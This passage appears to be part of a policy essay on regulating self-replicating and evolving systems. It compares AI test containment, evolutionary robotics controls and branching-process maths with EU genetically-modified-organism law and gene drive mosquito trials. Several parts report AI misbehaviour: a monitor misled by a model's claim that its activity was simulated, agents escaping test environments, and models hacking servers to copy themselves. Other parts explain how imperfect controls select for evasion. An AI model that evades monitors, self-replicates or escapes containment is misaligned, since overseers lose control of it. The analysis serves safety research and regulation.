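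Automated monitors, like the model itself, can mistake real activity for a simulation. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

### What a regulator could ask for

A regulator therefore needs proof that the simulation is separated from the real world, and that proof must not depend on the system's outputs or on whether it classifies its environment as simulated. UK AISI now holds that test environments must prevent harm even if models behave unexpectedly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures.

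For the weeding robot, an inspector could check that nobody has connected the motors. For a network agent, the operator could test just before the run whether the outside world can be reached from inside the environment, and show records of those attempts along with a log of outgoing traffic recorded on a machine the agent cannot alter. The operator could also show that it checked the names of invented targets against real ones, and that the commands for abandoning a task and shutting down the test both work. Somebody outside the testing team should probably confirm this, because Anthropic traced its first three incidents partly to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The operator would then have to prove that a run was only a simulation, and a prompt telling the model so would not count as proof.

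Some tests could not meet that standard because they need a live connection. In the UK institute's test, the model's messages could reach a real software maintainer, so for safety purposes it was not a simulation. A regulator could treat a test with controlled internet access as a trial confined by its network controls, and one with unrestricted access as open use. The operator would have to justify the connection, limit what the agent can reach and monitor the run live. After its incident, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed the tests' design (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It resumed most testing around the end of September.

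These measures are largely voluntary so far. The Australian document is guidance, and UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is not trying to impose requirements on developers, though its work could later inform formal technical standards.

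## Why are systems that reproduce and vary a separate case?

If a weeding robot that cannot reproduce escapes, its owner has only one robot to find. It may do some damage first, but its design is still the one the team tested. A robot that can copy itself might be twenty robots by the time anyone finds it. If the copies also vary, some have designs that nobody has tested, and those that are hardest to catch have the most time to copy themselves.

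Copying and varying are separate abilities, and a system needs both to evolve without outside help. *The Selfish Machine* lists the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, offspring inherit the differences, and the differences affect survival and reproduction. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, gives an example of each ability without the other. Engineers often improve bus schedules with a program that mutates them and keeps the best, but a schedule cannot copy itself, so nothing spreads once the program stops. A language model that copies its own file reproduces, but every copy is identical, so selection has no differences to act on.

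### Designing the process instead of the robot

Engineers who evolve robots have less direct influence over the result than engineers who design them. Eiben and colleagues call this second-order design. To evolve a weeding robot, engineers choose how the genotype encodes a body, how mutation alters the genotype and what counts as good weeding, rather than choosing the robot's arm and wheels. The process may then produce robots they never imagined, so safety rules have to apply to the process as well as to any particular robot.

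Evolution is also wasteful because it finds good designs by producing many bad ones. In hardware, each bad design is a physical machine with a fairly arbitrary shape and behaviour. Some of the biggest changes are hard to predict because they come when an existing feature takes on a new function. For example, an arm that evolved to pull up weeds might turn out to be good at opening gates.

None of this requires clever robots. Eiben and colleagues argue that animal-level intelligence would be enough to do significant harm, because the robots have bodies and could cooperate, as ants and wasps do. They describe three risks:

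- **Multiplication.** The population grows until it uses up space, energy or raw materials. The comparison is with locusts, which are harmless singly but can strip the crops from a vast area.
- **Maladaptation.** Robots evolve behaviour that helps with their task and harms people. They might take houses apart for the stone or cut up car tyres for the rubber, and in extreme cases hurt people who get in their way.
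- **Domination.** Robots become better than people at so many things that they end up arranging human life, perhaps kindly, much as a parent limits where a child may go.

Domination is the most speculative of these. Maladaptation is the same problem of badly chosen goals that produced Karl Sims's falling towers, except that here a harmful solution reproduces. Multiplication is the easiest to analyse because much of it is arithmetic.

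### Seven controls and how they might fail

The most important control that Eiben and colleagues propose is to have all offspring built by a central facility rather than by the robots themselves. Its staff could then count the offspring, limit how many they make in a day and test each one before it leaves. Closing the facility would stop evolution, but it would not stop the robots already in the field, so they would need their own off switches.

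The authors consider it very unlikely, but conceivable, that robots would find a way to reproduce elsewhere, which they call the "Jurassic Park scenario". As a precaution, they suggest making every robot depend on an ingredient whose supply people control. For the weeding robot, this could be a chip that only the facility stocks. The control would fail if a variant managed without the chip or took one from a broken robot. This is conceivable, since the Columbia group has already built machines that grow by absorbing parts of other machines. A central facility also does little to control the fleets described earlier, in which robots send each other controllers by radio. To control reproduction in those fleets, the operator would have to block direct exchange and pass every new controller through a server.

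Staff can screen a robot before it is built, because its genotype is a file they can examine and delete if it fails a safety test. They can also keep a complete family tree of the population. But predicting a robot's behaviour from its file requires a simulator, which is subject to the reality gap. Eiben and colleagues would therefore also test "newborn" robots before release. By the 3/n rule, 300 trials without a failure show only that a design fails in less than about 1% of trials. A manufacturer of fixed robots can spread the cost of much longer testing over every unit it sells, whereas an evolving population keeps producing new designs that have no test record.

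Another proposal is to predict how the whole population will change. Robots are easier to study than animals in one respect, because people can log their communications, movements and sensor readings. But Eiben and colleagues accept that current methods cannot predict real-world robot evolution, and that there may be fundamental limits to prediction when many robots interact in a changing environment. They point out that weather forecasts and epidemic models are useful without being exact. Inexact forecasts also seem useful for questions such as how fast a robot population will grow, but less so for new behaviours, because a forecaster has to think of a behaviour before modelling it.

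Designers could also build in values, for example by making robots that have no tendency to reproduce outside the facility. But the system works by random change, so the values may mutate too. Somebody would have to check that each new robot still had them, and Eiben and colleagues say this needs new technology for combining unchangeable values with adaptable features.

They think it more realistic that robots would evade monitoring by no longer sharing their operational data. A compulsory recorder, like the flight recorder in an aircraft, would partly solve this. The facility would have to install it as a standard part, because a recorder specified in the genotype could shrink or disappear over the generations.

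The last escape route depends on people. Robots might evolve large eyes, appealing sounds or a charming walk, and an operator who had grown fond of them might give them extra energy, let them reproduce or hesitate to use the kill switch. No robot would need to intend this, because robots that people like would simply leave more offspring. A permit that lapsed automatically unless somebody renewed it would depend less on the operator's feelings. (Eiben and colleagues also ask who is responsible for what evolved robots do, and whether people might come to owe them protection.)

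The controls most likely to last are those outside the robot's heritable specification, such as the locked facility, the scarce chip and the standard recorder. Mutation cannot alter them directly, but it can still produce robots that get around them. Eiben and colleagues expect an arms race in which people must keep adjusting the controls.

### What one escape can lead to

If a machine escapes with the means to copy itself, what happens next depends mainly on the average number of copies each machine makes before it breaks down or somebody catches it.

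If each machine produces an average of 1.1 new machines, the expected population after 100 generations is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800 machines for each one that escaped. At a week per generation, this would take just under two years.

The expected figure is misleading by itself, because many lines die out early. Assume that the number of copies per machine follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a steady average rate. A machine that averages 1.1 copies then has a probability of e⁻¹·¹, or about 0.33, of making none. Let q be the probability that the line from a single machine eventually dies out. This happens only if the line from every one of its copies dies out, which for Poisson numbers gives

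q = e^(1.1(q − 1)).

The equation has two solutions, 1 and about 0.824, and the smaller is the extinction probability. One escape therefore founds a lasting line with probability 1 − 0.824, or about 0.18. For ten independent escapes, the probability that at least one founds a lasting line is 1 − 0.824¹⁰, or about 0.86. The surviving lines average about 78,000 machines after 100 generations, which offsets the extinct lines in the overall average.

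| Average copies per machine | Probability that one escape founds a lasting line | Probability that at least one of ten does | Share of copies to destroy to bring the average down to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 1% |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | over 0.99 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.80 | over 0.99 | 50% |

If an escaped system copies itself from each machine to fewer than one other machine on average, every line of copies eventually dies out, though some do harm first. At an average of 0.9, an escape reaches ten machines on average, including the original, and at 0.99 it reaches a hundred.

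A production cap at a central facility replaces exponential growth with steady growth, as long as robots reproduce only there. If the facility makes at most ten robots a day, it makes at most 3,650 in a year, however well they perform.

A lower cap does reduce the number of robots that could escape. Suppose each of the 3,650 robots has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping and then reproducing at an average of 1.1 copies per robot. The probability that the year's production starts a lasting line of descendants is about 47%. Halving the cap reduces this to about 27%, while bringing the average outside the facility below 1 reduces it to zero in this model. A regulator should therefore want evidence about reproduction outside the facility as well as a limit on production inside it. The scarce chip is useful because a robot that cannot get one makes no copies.

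The calculation treats the robots as independent, but ten that escape through the same hole in the fence into the same weather are not. It also ignores limits on resources, and 13,800 machines may be far more than a district could support. Scarcity hardly affects a line while it is small, though, which is when most extinctions happen, so ignoring it makes the 0.18 only slightly too high. By the time shortages stop the growth, the robots may already have caused the depletion that Eiben and colleagues fear.

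The most serious omission is evolution. Suppose that escaped robots average 0.9 copies each, but one copy in 1,000 has a mutation that raises its average to 1.1. An escape produces nine copies on average before the line dies out, and a mutant has about a 0.18 chance of founding a line that lasts. The chance that an escape leads to a lasting mutant line is therefore about 9 × 0.001 × 0.18, or 0.16%. After 1,000 escapes, the chance of at least one such line is roughly 80%. An average just below 1 is thus much less safe for machines that vary than for exact copies, and the safety margin has to allow for how the machines might change.

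### When control selects for escape

*Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026 by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, treats this problem more generally. It covers any AI system whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, and it is the source of the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings. In ecosystem settings, experiments with digital organisms have repeatedly produced cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. For example, parasites evolved in Tierra, a simulated world where small programs compete for memory and processing time, and other programs then evolved to exploit those parasites.

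The paper's central claim about containment is that any imperfect control favours whatever can evade it. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, and the paper predicts the same result from attempts to control evolving AI.

Suppose 1,000 weeding robots escape, and each would make three copies if left alone. Inspectors find them by their radio signals and destroy 90% of the copies before they reproduce, leaving an average of 0.3 surviving copies per robot. One of the 1,000 has a faulty transmitter that its copies inherit, and the inspectors catch only half of those copies, leaving an average of 1.5. After ten generations, the ordinary robots are almost certainly gone, and the expected number with the faulty transmitter is about 58. If the inspectors had done nothing, there would be about 59 million robots, nearly all of them easy to find.

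So imperfect control may still be well worth having, since in this example it cuts the population by a factor of a million. But the inspectors' method works badly on the robots that remain, so their early success is weak evidence of how they will do later. The inspectors would do better to use a second method straight away, one that does not depend on the radio, because a robot would then need two unusual traits to survive.

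*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, also argues that selecting AI for cognitive ability differs from breeding farm animals, because people rely on their own cognitive ability to stay in control. Farmers have selected for traits such as milk yield, which do not affect people's ability to control the animals. AI would not need superhuman intelligence to be dangerous, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without having any intelligence. AI could also evolve faster than organisms do, because a system can pass on what it has learned and improve its successors by design instead of relying on lucky mutations.

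The authors want people to control replication and to treat variants of a model as genetic material. According to the announcement, control over the reproduction of AI systems must be centralised, "absolute and complete". The branching calculation suggests that every line of machines can still die out if controls occasionally fail, provided that each machine produces well below one copy on average and the machines cannot change much. Complete control is easier to defend for machines that can change a great deal.

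### Domesticated or feral?

The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that blind evolution of AI in the wild would be dangerous but doubts that it is close. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he compares today's AI systems to domestic animals, because companies, customers and regulators choose which models survive and mostly prefer obedient and helpful ones. He argues that such selection is no more likely than dog breeding to produce a drive for dominance. An AI system would first have to go feral, reproducing without human supervision over many generations.

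Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of the resulting agents, as a step towards an ecosystem setting. Boudry objects that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring, and that no agent reproduces outside the experiment. This objection seems right. The search is open-ended, but it remains a breeder setting as long as people set the tests and can stop the program.

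The right term is less clear when anyone can download, alter and share a model. Müller and colleagues say that this looks more like ecology than husbandry, because many users select for many things, including the ability to evade filters or attack computers. Boudry replies that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of independent breeders, and that a criminal who breeds a model for hacking is still a breeder. That use of the word is reasonable, but it does little to reassure a regulator, because a criminal may well select for the ability to spread and hide, the traits that an ecosystem would favour. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that no one can enforce the distinction without measurable thresholds.

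Boudry also denies that greater ability brings a desire to escape. Over several decades, chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a chess program does nothing except choose moves. The agents in the 2026 incidents could run code and use networks. Some left their test environments while pursuing tasks people had given them, and they did not need an evolved drive or a wish for freedom to do so.

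PNAS later published a shorter version of Boudry's critique, and the original authors replied in July in *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026). They argued that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and behavioural tests tend to miss rare catastrophic failures. They added that deceptive systems could gain influence over people and perhaps use it to acquire the ability to reproduce with variation. They also cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves. They conceded that this copying is not yet a result of evolution, but said it makes a transition to the ecosystem setting possible.

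Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that farmers bred animals for thousands of years by appearance and behaviour, with no knowledge of genetics. Boudry also argued that a language model that seems to deceive is imitating the human text it learned from, since its own survival does not depend on deceiving anyone. The breeding argument does not solve the problem of rare failures. Unlike a breeder who misjudges one dog, a developer who misjudges a model may have released millions of copies of it. The survival argument holds for a model that a company runs and can withdraw, but it would fail for a model that copied itself from machine to machine, because deceiving an administrator could determine whether a copy made further copies.

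The two sides disagree less in practice than their exchange suggests. Both support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. Boudry thinks that AI systems will probably go feral at some point, through accident or malice, and that they would be very hard to eradicate. Attempts to eradicate them would, in Boudry's view, select for hardier ones. Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one with computer viruses, in which domesticated AI helps to hunt down the feral kind, but sees no reason to expect human extinction. The two sides disagree about how soon such agents could arise and how much damage they would do. In a separate dispute over the precautionary principle, they also disagree about how far to act on fears that nobody can yet confirm.

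### Can AI systems already copy themselves?

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy includes the language model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), the application code and the software needed to run it.

In 2025, *RepliBench* divided a model's ability to replicate by itself into 86 tasks, which covered obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on new computers and keeping them running there. The five leading models tested passed many of the tasks but struggled with others, such as the identity checks that some providers require of customers. The researchers concluded that none of the models was a credible threat at the time. UK AISI, which developed the test, explains that a model that fails some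 of the tasks probably cannot replicate by itself, but a model that passes them all might still fail to put the steps together.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), the AI safety group Palisade Research reported that models whose weights anyone can download broke into a deliberately vulnerable server, copied themselves to it in full and started a working replica. The replica then did the same to another target. Earlier experiments had mostly given the model access to the new machine in advance.

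Anthropic tested smaller models and cheaper hardware in October. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes two experiments. In one, the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each, where it ran slowly. In the other, they placed a self-copying program on one of eight simulated devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model with downloadable weights, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the full sequence. Anthropic forecast that a small model could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and that infections would then double every few days. If they doubled every three days, one infected device would become about 1,000 in a month.

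Critics question how much of this would work on a defended network. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, on the Palisade study. He compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Gregory Kurtzer, the head of a software company, pointed out that Anthropic's researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without a login. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also describes simplified tests with some security steps removed.

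Given these objections, the experiments show only that some models can carry out the whole sequence when the targets are weak and somebody has set them the task. They do not measure how many copies a model would make on average on real networks, which is the figure used in the branching calculation. But many household devices are poorly secured, so well-defended companies are not the only relevant comparison. The 2026 incidents also showed that models can break into real systems, which is one step in the sequence.

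Copying alone is not evolution, but one result from Anthropic's tests comes closer to it. When small models left notes for later copies, their success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The weights stayed the same, but the copies inherited notes that changed how well they did. If copies on different devices kept different notes, and some notes helped the copies that had them to spread, all of Lewontin's conditions would be met.

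Hintze showed in November 2026 that a language model can also pass on random mutations. The experiment used a tiny model and a 1,791-byte program that served as its genome. Running the program trained a new model to write out the program's text, and what that model wrote served as the program for the next generation. Any copying error was a mutation. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 offspring were exact copies, and all the others had fatal errors. Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments that had no effect on the program. One model carried a harmless misspelling in a comment, and all 20 of its offspring inherited it. In further experiments, such models improved under selection and adapted to narrow niches.

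All of this happened in an isolated test environment, and Hintze considers the method infeasible for large models for now, because a model that reproduced by training its successor would need billions of words of text and days of processing in every generation. Selection tended to reduce the mutation rate, and a language model, unlike an organism, can reduce its own to zero. This suggests a fairly simple safeguard for software that has a legitimate reason to copy itself. The operator could compare each copy, including any notes or memory it carries, with the original and refuse to run any that differs. This check would keep the population from evolving, but the operator would still need a separate limit on its size.

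## How do engineered organisms get permission to leave the laboratory?

Genetically modified crops and insects already copy themselves and vary, and European countries have shared a law on releasing them since 1990. The current version, the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), is based on the concern that released organisms may reproduce, cross national borders and have irreversible effects. It therefore provides for release in stages, with a new decision at each stage.

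### From the laboratory to the market in Europe

Suppose a company modifies maize to produce a protein that kills a caterpillar pest. The early work takes place indoors, and a separate EU law governs the contained use of modified micro-organisms, such as the bacteria that first carry the new gene. Many member states apply similar rules to modified plants and animals. The EU law sorts activities into four classes, from negligible risk (class 1) to high risk (class 4), and the class determines the minimum containment. Class 1 work needs little more than good laboratory practice, while class 4 work needs sealed rooms with filtered air. A laboratory that has registered its premises can begin class 1 work without further permission, but for classes 3 and 4 it must wait for the authority's explicit consent.

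The company then wants to plant the maize outdoors. The directive defines deliberate release as intentionally introducing a modified organism into the environment without specific containment measures that limit its contact with people and nature and provide a high level of safety. Testing a weeding robot in a fenced plot is a confined trial, but a fenced plot of maize normally counts as a deliberate release because maize spreads by pollen, which a fence does not stop.

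Before applying, the company must carry out an environmental risk assessment that covers all effects, whether direct or indirect, immediate or delayed. For instance, the protein might kill butterflies that eat no maize but live at the edge of the field, or the gene might spread into a neighbour's crop and cause trouble years later. The assessment is done case by case, for this particular plant in this particular environment. The company sends it to the national authority with a technical dossier and plans for safety and emergencies. It may not plant anything until the authority consents, and the authority should consent only once it is satisfied that the release will be safe.

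Consent for a research release under Part B of the directive does not allow the company to sell the seed. Selling it requires a separate consent under Part C for "placing on the market", which the directive defines as making the organism available to third parties, for payment or free of charge. A company therefore needs Part C consent even to give seed away, unless the seed is for authorised research releases or contained work.

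Recitals 24 and 25 in the preamble connect these stages. Recital 24 sets out the step-by-step principle, under which people should reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, taking each step only if their evaluation of the earlier ones indicates that they can. Recital 25 adds that no organism intended for release should be considered for the market without satisfactory field testing in ecosystems that its use could affect. Good greenhouse results are therefore not enough, however many there are. Trials in a dry Spanish valley would also do little to support an application to grow the maize beside Dutch wetlands.

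The first marketing consent lasts for a fixed period, during which the company must follow a monitoring plan meant to detect delayed and unforeseen effects, and sellers must keep the product traceable. When the consent comes up for renewal, the authority can revise any of its conditions. If somebody releases a modified organism without authorisation, the government has to ensure that the release ends, begin remedial action if necessary and inform the public. An authority can order a company to stop selling seed, but pollen that has already spread can't be reliably recovered. On retrieval, recital 45 of the preamble says only that "means should be sought" to make it easier to control or retrieve modified organisms in the event of severe risk.

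These rules apply only to organisms whose genes people have changed in ways that mating and natural recombination would not. The directive also exempts some older techniques with a long safety record. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this exemption does not cover newer gene-editing methods, so a plant with one small edit needed the same permits as a plant with a bacterial gene. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed on a reform that would exempt plants from most of the rules once an authority had verified that their edits could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Plants with more extensive changes would remain under the rules, as would plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce known insecticides. The reform would make permits depend more on what the change was than on how the breeder made it.

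### How binding is the step-by-step principle?

The step-by-step principle appears in the directive's preamble but not in its articles. *Legal implications of the step-by-step principle* (von Kries and Winter, 2011) therefore concludes that it is not a self-standing condition of authorisation in EU law. An authority cannot refuse a permit merely because the applicant skipped a step. The principle does guide how authorities interpret the articles, including which documents an applicant must submit and how to judge the risk assessment.

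Member states have some freedom in how they turn a directive into national law. German law requires the risk assessment to draw on experience from earlier steps. Austria made the principle binding, so a release there may go ahead only if the assessment of the earlier step supports it.

Even the weaker version puts the burden of proof on the applicant. According to Von Kries and Winter, an authority can insist on data about the organism and its effects, a proper environmental risk analysis, extra tests where there are grounds to suspect a particular harm, and an analysis of the uncertainty in all the results. An applicant cannot argue that a safety measure is impossible because the science does not exist yet, since the earlier steps were the time to develop it. The applicant must also submit everything that earlier tests found, favourable or not.

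Applicants often argue that earlier trials showed no adverse effects. According to von Kries and Winter, this argument is acceptable only if those trials tested for the effect in question. If the maize company ran small plots for three summers and reported no harm, but nobody counted butterflies, its record is no evidence about whether the maize harms butterflies. Similarly, a robot's clean record in a simulator that contains no people is no evidence that it is safe around people.

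The law does little to prevent this, because neither EU nor national law lets an authority order a test whose only purpose is to inform the next step. The authority can ask for the butterfly data when the company applies to expand, and refuse consent if the data are missing, but it could not have made the company count butterflies during the first summer. Von Kries and Winter suggest non-binding guidance on which tests belong at which step. That would probably help honest applicants, who lose years when they discover late what they should have measured. A stricter system could list the required measurements in the first permit.

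Monitoring after release cannot fill the gap either, because its purpose is to find effects that nobody anticipated. An authority that already has reason to suspect a harm must require the test before release. Von Kries and Winter also found that authorities often waive studies by calling the remaining risk "negligible" or "tolerable". They argue that society should accept such a risk only in return for a benefit, such as scientific progress from a trial or more environmentally friendly farming from a commercial crop.

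Von Kries and Winter's comparison of regulatory systems suggests that formal stages are not enough to make a system cautious. China wrote the most explicit stages into law: restricted field testing under controlled conditions, then enlarged testing under natural conditions with safety measures, then large-scale "productive testing" before commercial use. Developers must report the results of one stage when they apply for the next. But the standard for passing was vague, and von Kries and Winter judged the Chinese system less precautionary than the European one. Brazil's biotechnology law did not include the principle of testing in stages. In the United States, several agencies share the work under older laws, and the principle appeared only in a 1986 policy document.

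### The four phases for modified mosquitoes

Malaria researchers want to release modified mosquitoes, which move around by themselves and bite people, so they have had to spell out the stages in more detail. The World Health Organization (WHO) published a guidance framework for testing modified mosquitoes in 2014, and a working group of scientists and policy experts later adapted it to gene drive mosquitoes, a more difficult kind. *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (James, Collins and colleagues, 2018) sets out both the WHO's four phases and the group's changes.

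| Phase | Where the mosquitoes are | What researchers want to learn | What must come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laboratory and insectary | Whether the modification works, is safe and stays stable over generations | Secure containment and trained staff |
| 2 | Outdoor cages or small, ecologically isolated sites | How the mosquitoes behave in natural surroundings | Satisfactory laboratory results on safety and effectiveness |
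| 3 | Open releases of increasing size, duration and complexity | Effects on the mosquito population, then on infection and disease in people | Satisfactory results from the confined tests |
| 4 | Routine use against malaria | Whether the product stays effective and safe in practice | Successful open trials and a decision by national authorities |

Each new phase also requires regulatory and ethical approval and, according to the working group, social acceptance. The researchers have to update the risk assessment before each phase because a larger release exposes more people and more of the environment.

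Phase 3 is a series of trials because a mosquito that performs well in one village may not do so in another. Mosquito numbers rise and fall with the rains, some places have much more malaria than others, and other species may carry the disease too. The early trials can measure effects on mosquitoes, such as their numbers, but measuring whether fewer people fall ill takes a larger trial.

The researchers agree on the criteria in advance by writing a target product profile, which states how effective, safe, stable and practical the finished product should be. They then compare the results of each stage with this profile. James and colleagues want researchers to consult affected communities and the government while drafting it. They also want researchers to justify each trial by the information it will produce, so that nobody can defend a risky early release merely by pointing to the eventual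 benefit.

That benefit could be very large. Malaria caused an estimated 445,000 deaths in 2016, and 90% of cases and deaths were in sub-Saharan Africa. Under the WHO framework, the safety expected of modified mosquitoes should be proportionate to that expected of other mosquito controls, and regulators should consider both the danger of release and the risks of leaving things as they are, which include deaths from malaria while a product awaits a permit.

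### Why a small release may not stay small

The phases depend on small releases staying limited, but gene drives spread through a population by biased inheritance.

A mosquito has two copies of each chromosome and normally passes a gene found on only one copy to half its offspring. A gene drive based on CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, raises that share. The drive sits on one chromosome and makes an enzyme that cuts the other at the matching place. The cell repairs the cut by copying the sequence from the intact chromosome, including the drive. The mosquito now has the drive on both chromosomes and passes it to nearly all its offspring, where the process repeats.

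Let q be the share of chromosomes in the population that carry the drive, and let c be the probability that the cutting and copying succeed. If the mosquitoes mate at random and the drive does them no harm, the share in the next generation is

q′ = q + c·q(1 − q).

For an ordinary gene, c is zero and the share stays the same. If c is 1, the share without the drive is squared each generation. A drive that starts at 1% reaches about 28% after five generations, 72% after seven and over 99% after nine, which takes nine months at a month per generation. Real populations mix less thoroughly than this calculation assumes, so the spread from one village to the next would take longer.

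The drive can also spread when it harms its carriers. Suppose that each carrier leaves a fraction s fewer offspring than other mosquitoes. While the drive is rare, its share multiplies in each generation by about

(1 + c)(1 − s).

With c at 0.9, this is greater than 1 as long as s is below about 0.47. A drive could therefore become more common even if its carriers had over 40% fewer offspring, whereas natural selection would make an ordinary gene with that effect rarer. This is why researchers can hope to use a drive to reduce a mosquito population.

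The multiplier corresponds to the average number of copies per escaped machine in the previous section's calculation. At 1.9, the value for a harmless drive with c at 0.9, a single copy of the drive would have a probability of about 0.77 of founding a lasting line under the same Poisson assumption. Laboratory mosquitoes may do worse than that in the wild, but an escape of a few dozen would still be serious. The size of the first release then affects how soon the drive spreads much more than how far.

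James and colleagues call such systems "low-threshold" drives, because they can establish themselves from a low initial number. Some proposed versions would suppress the population, for instance by reducing fertility or the number of female offspring. Others would replace it with mosquitoes that transmit malaria poorly. A replacement drive has to persist for as long as malaria does, so designing it to disappear would defeat its purpose. Persistence makes a drive cheap and effective, but it also makes the drive hard to remove if it turns out to do harm.

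The target population can evolve too. If some mosquitoes have a slightly different DNA sequence at the target site, the enzyme may fail to cut it, and if the drive harms its carriers, these mosquitoes will leave more offspring. James and colleagues expect resistance to appear eventually, as it has with insecticides and malaria drugs. Resistance may therefore defeat the drive, but it isn't a reliable safety measure because it could come long after any damage.

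### Changing the phases for gene drives

The working group kept the order of the WHO phases but moved the most important decision to the end of laboratory testing. With an ordinary modified mosquito, regulators can learn from a small release before deciding whether to allow a large one. With a low-threshold drive, that later decision may have no effect, because the modification keeps spreading after the releases stop. James and colleagues borrowed this approach from biological control, in which people release an insect or a fungus to attack a pest and expect it to spread and persist.

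More of the evidence therefore has to be gathered indoors. Researchers observe the important traits over multiple generations, using large indoor cages that imitate natural conditions where appropriate, and put the measurements into computer models that predict the effects of an open release. The models also help them choose how many generations to observe. James and colleagues caution that a model is only as good as its data and recommend collecting baseline measurements at the field site beforehand. Calibrating a robot simulator is a similar problem, except that a robot team can correct its simulator after a bad trial.

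The group describes field trials after the laboratory stage as a continuum of expanding releases and no longer tries to divide them into separate phases. An outdoor cage trial may come first, but the group did not consider it essential. The first open release should be small and as geographically isolated as is practical. Researchers use later releases to measure the effect on mosquitoes and then on disease.

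A team could add another step by first testing a "self-limiting" mosquito, such as a nearly identical version without the drive. Its modification passes to only half of each carrier's offspring, so it becomes diluted and disappears if it harms its carriers at all. If the modification reduced carriers' fitness by 10% per generation, its frequency would fall from 1% to about 0.12% after 20 generations. James and colleagues say such a version could be used to answer specific safety questions or build trust in a new technology, to test the modification against local malaria parasites at lower risk, and to train staff in an unproven facility. Training is important because many breaches of containment come from people not following procedures.

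The step also has drawbacks. It takes time and money, may delay a product that could save lives, and cannot fully reproduce the effects of a version that persists. The group left the choice to be made case by case. A self-limiting version seems most useful for studying a mosquito's immediate behaviour, such as how far it flies, and least useful for studying what happens over decades.

James and colleagues also recommend that experts with no connection to the project assess the risks from all hazards, that the funders pay for this assessment, and that the results be public. Regulators would still do their own assessment.

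### A trial in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, an international research consortium, began cautiously in Burkina Faso. Its first modified mosquitoes there had no gene drive and were sterile males, which neither bite nor leave offspring. In July 2019, after the national biosafety agency approved the release, the team dusted about 6,400 of them with coloured powder, so that researchers could recognise any they recaptured, and released them in the village of Bana.

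The release could not have reduced malaria, as the team acknowledged. It showed that the modified males survived less well and travelled less far than the unmodified males released with them, which is useful to know before relying on a model of how such insects spread. The release posed very little risk because the modification disappeared with the insects that carried it.

In August 2025 the consortium released a second type of modified mosquito in another village. These males were fertile and had mostly male offspring, but again they carried no gene drive. Within two weeks the government of Burkina Faso suspended all of Target Malaria's work there and ordered the destruction of its modified mosquitoes. The consortium said it had complied with national law. It had worked in the country for more than a decade, and civil society groups had campaigned against the project before the suspension.

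The suspension was possible at so late a stage because of the sequence in which the team had worked. Officials could close the insectaries, and the fertile males' modification would become rarer without further releases. If the August release had contained a low-threshold drive, the same suspension would have closed the laboratory but left the drive in the fields. Withdrawing public consent can therefore achieve much more in a trial like this one than in a trial of a low-threshold drive, which is a further reason to settle the question before the mosquitoes leave the building.

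### Organisms that cross borders

Mosquitoes can fly from Burkina Faso into neighbouring countries, whose people did not elect its government. The main international law on engineered organisms crossing borders is the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, an agreement under the Convention on Biological Diversity that took effect in 2003. It covers "living modified organisms", which have a novel combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology.

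The central procedure of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is advance informed agreement. Before first shipping an engineered organism for release in another country, the exporter must notify that country's authority in writing and provide information for a risk assessment. The importing country has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and normally 270 days to decide. Silence does not count as consent. The country may refuse or impose conditions even if the science is uncertain. Organisms meant for contained use are exempt, and crops shipped as food or animal feed follow a simpler procedure.

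Advance informed agreement works for seed in a container, which has an exporter, a date and a port. A gene drive mosquito that flies across a border has none of these. If a country learns of a release that is likely to lead to such a crossing, with significant harmful effects, the protocol requires it to notify and consult its neighbours, but this is much weaker than giving them a right to refuse. A first release near a border should therefore have the neighbours' agreement in advance, even though the procedure was not written for that situation.

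The protocol's members have struggled to agree on what a good risk assessment contains. *Discussions on risk assessment of living modified organisms stuck in a loop* (Lim, 2025), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that in October 2025 a small minority of countries blocked further guidance on risk assessment.

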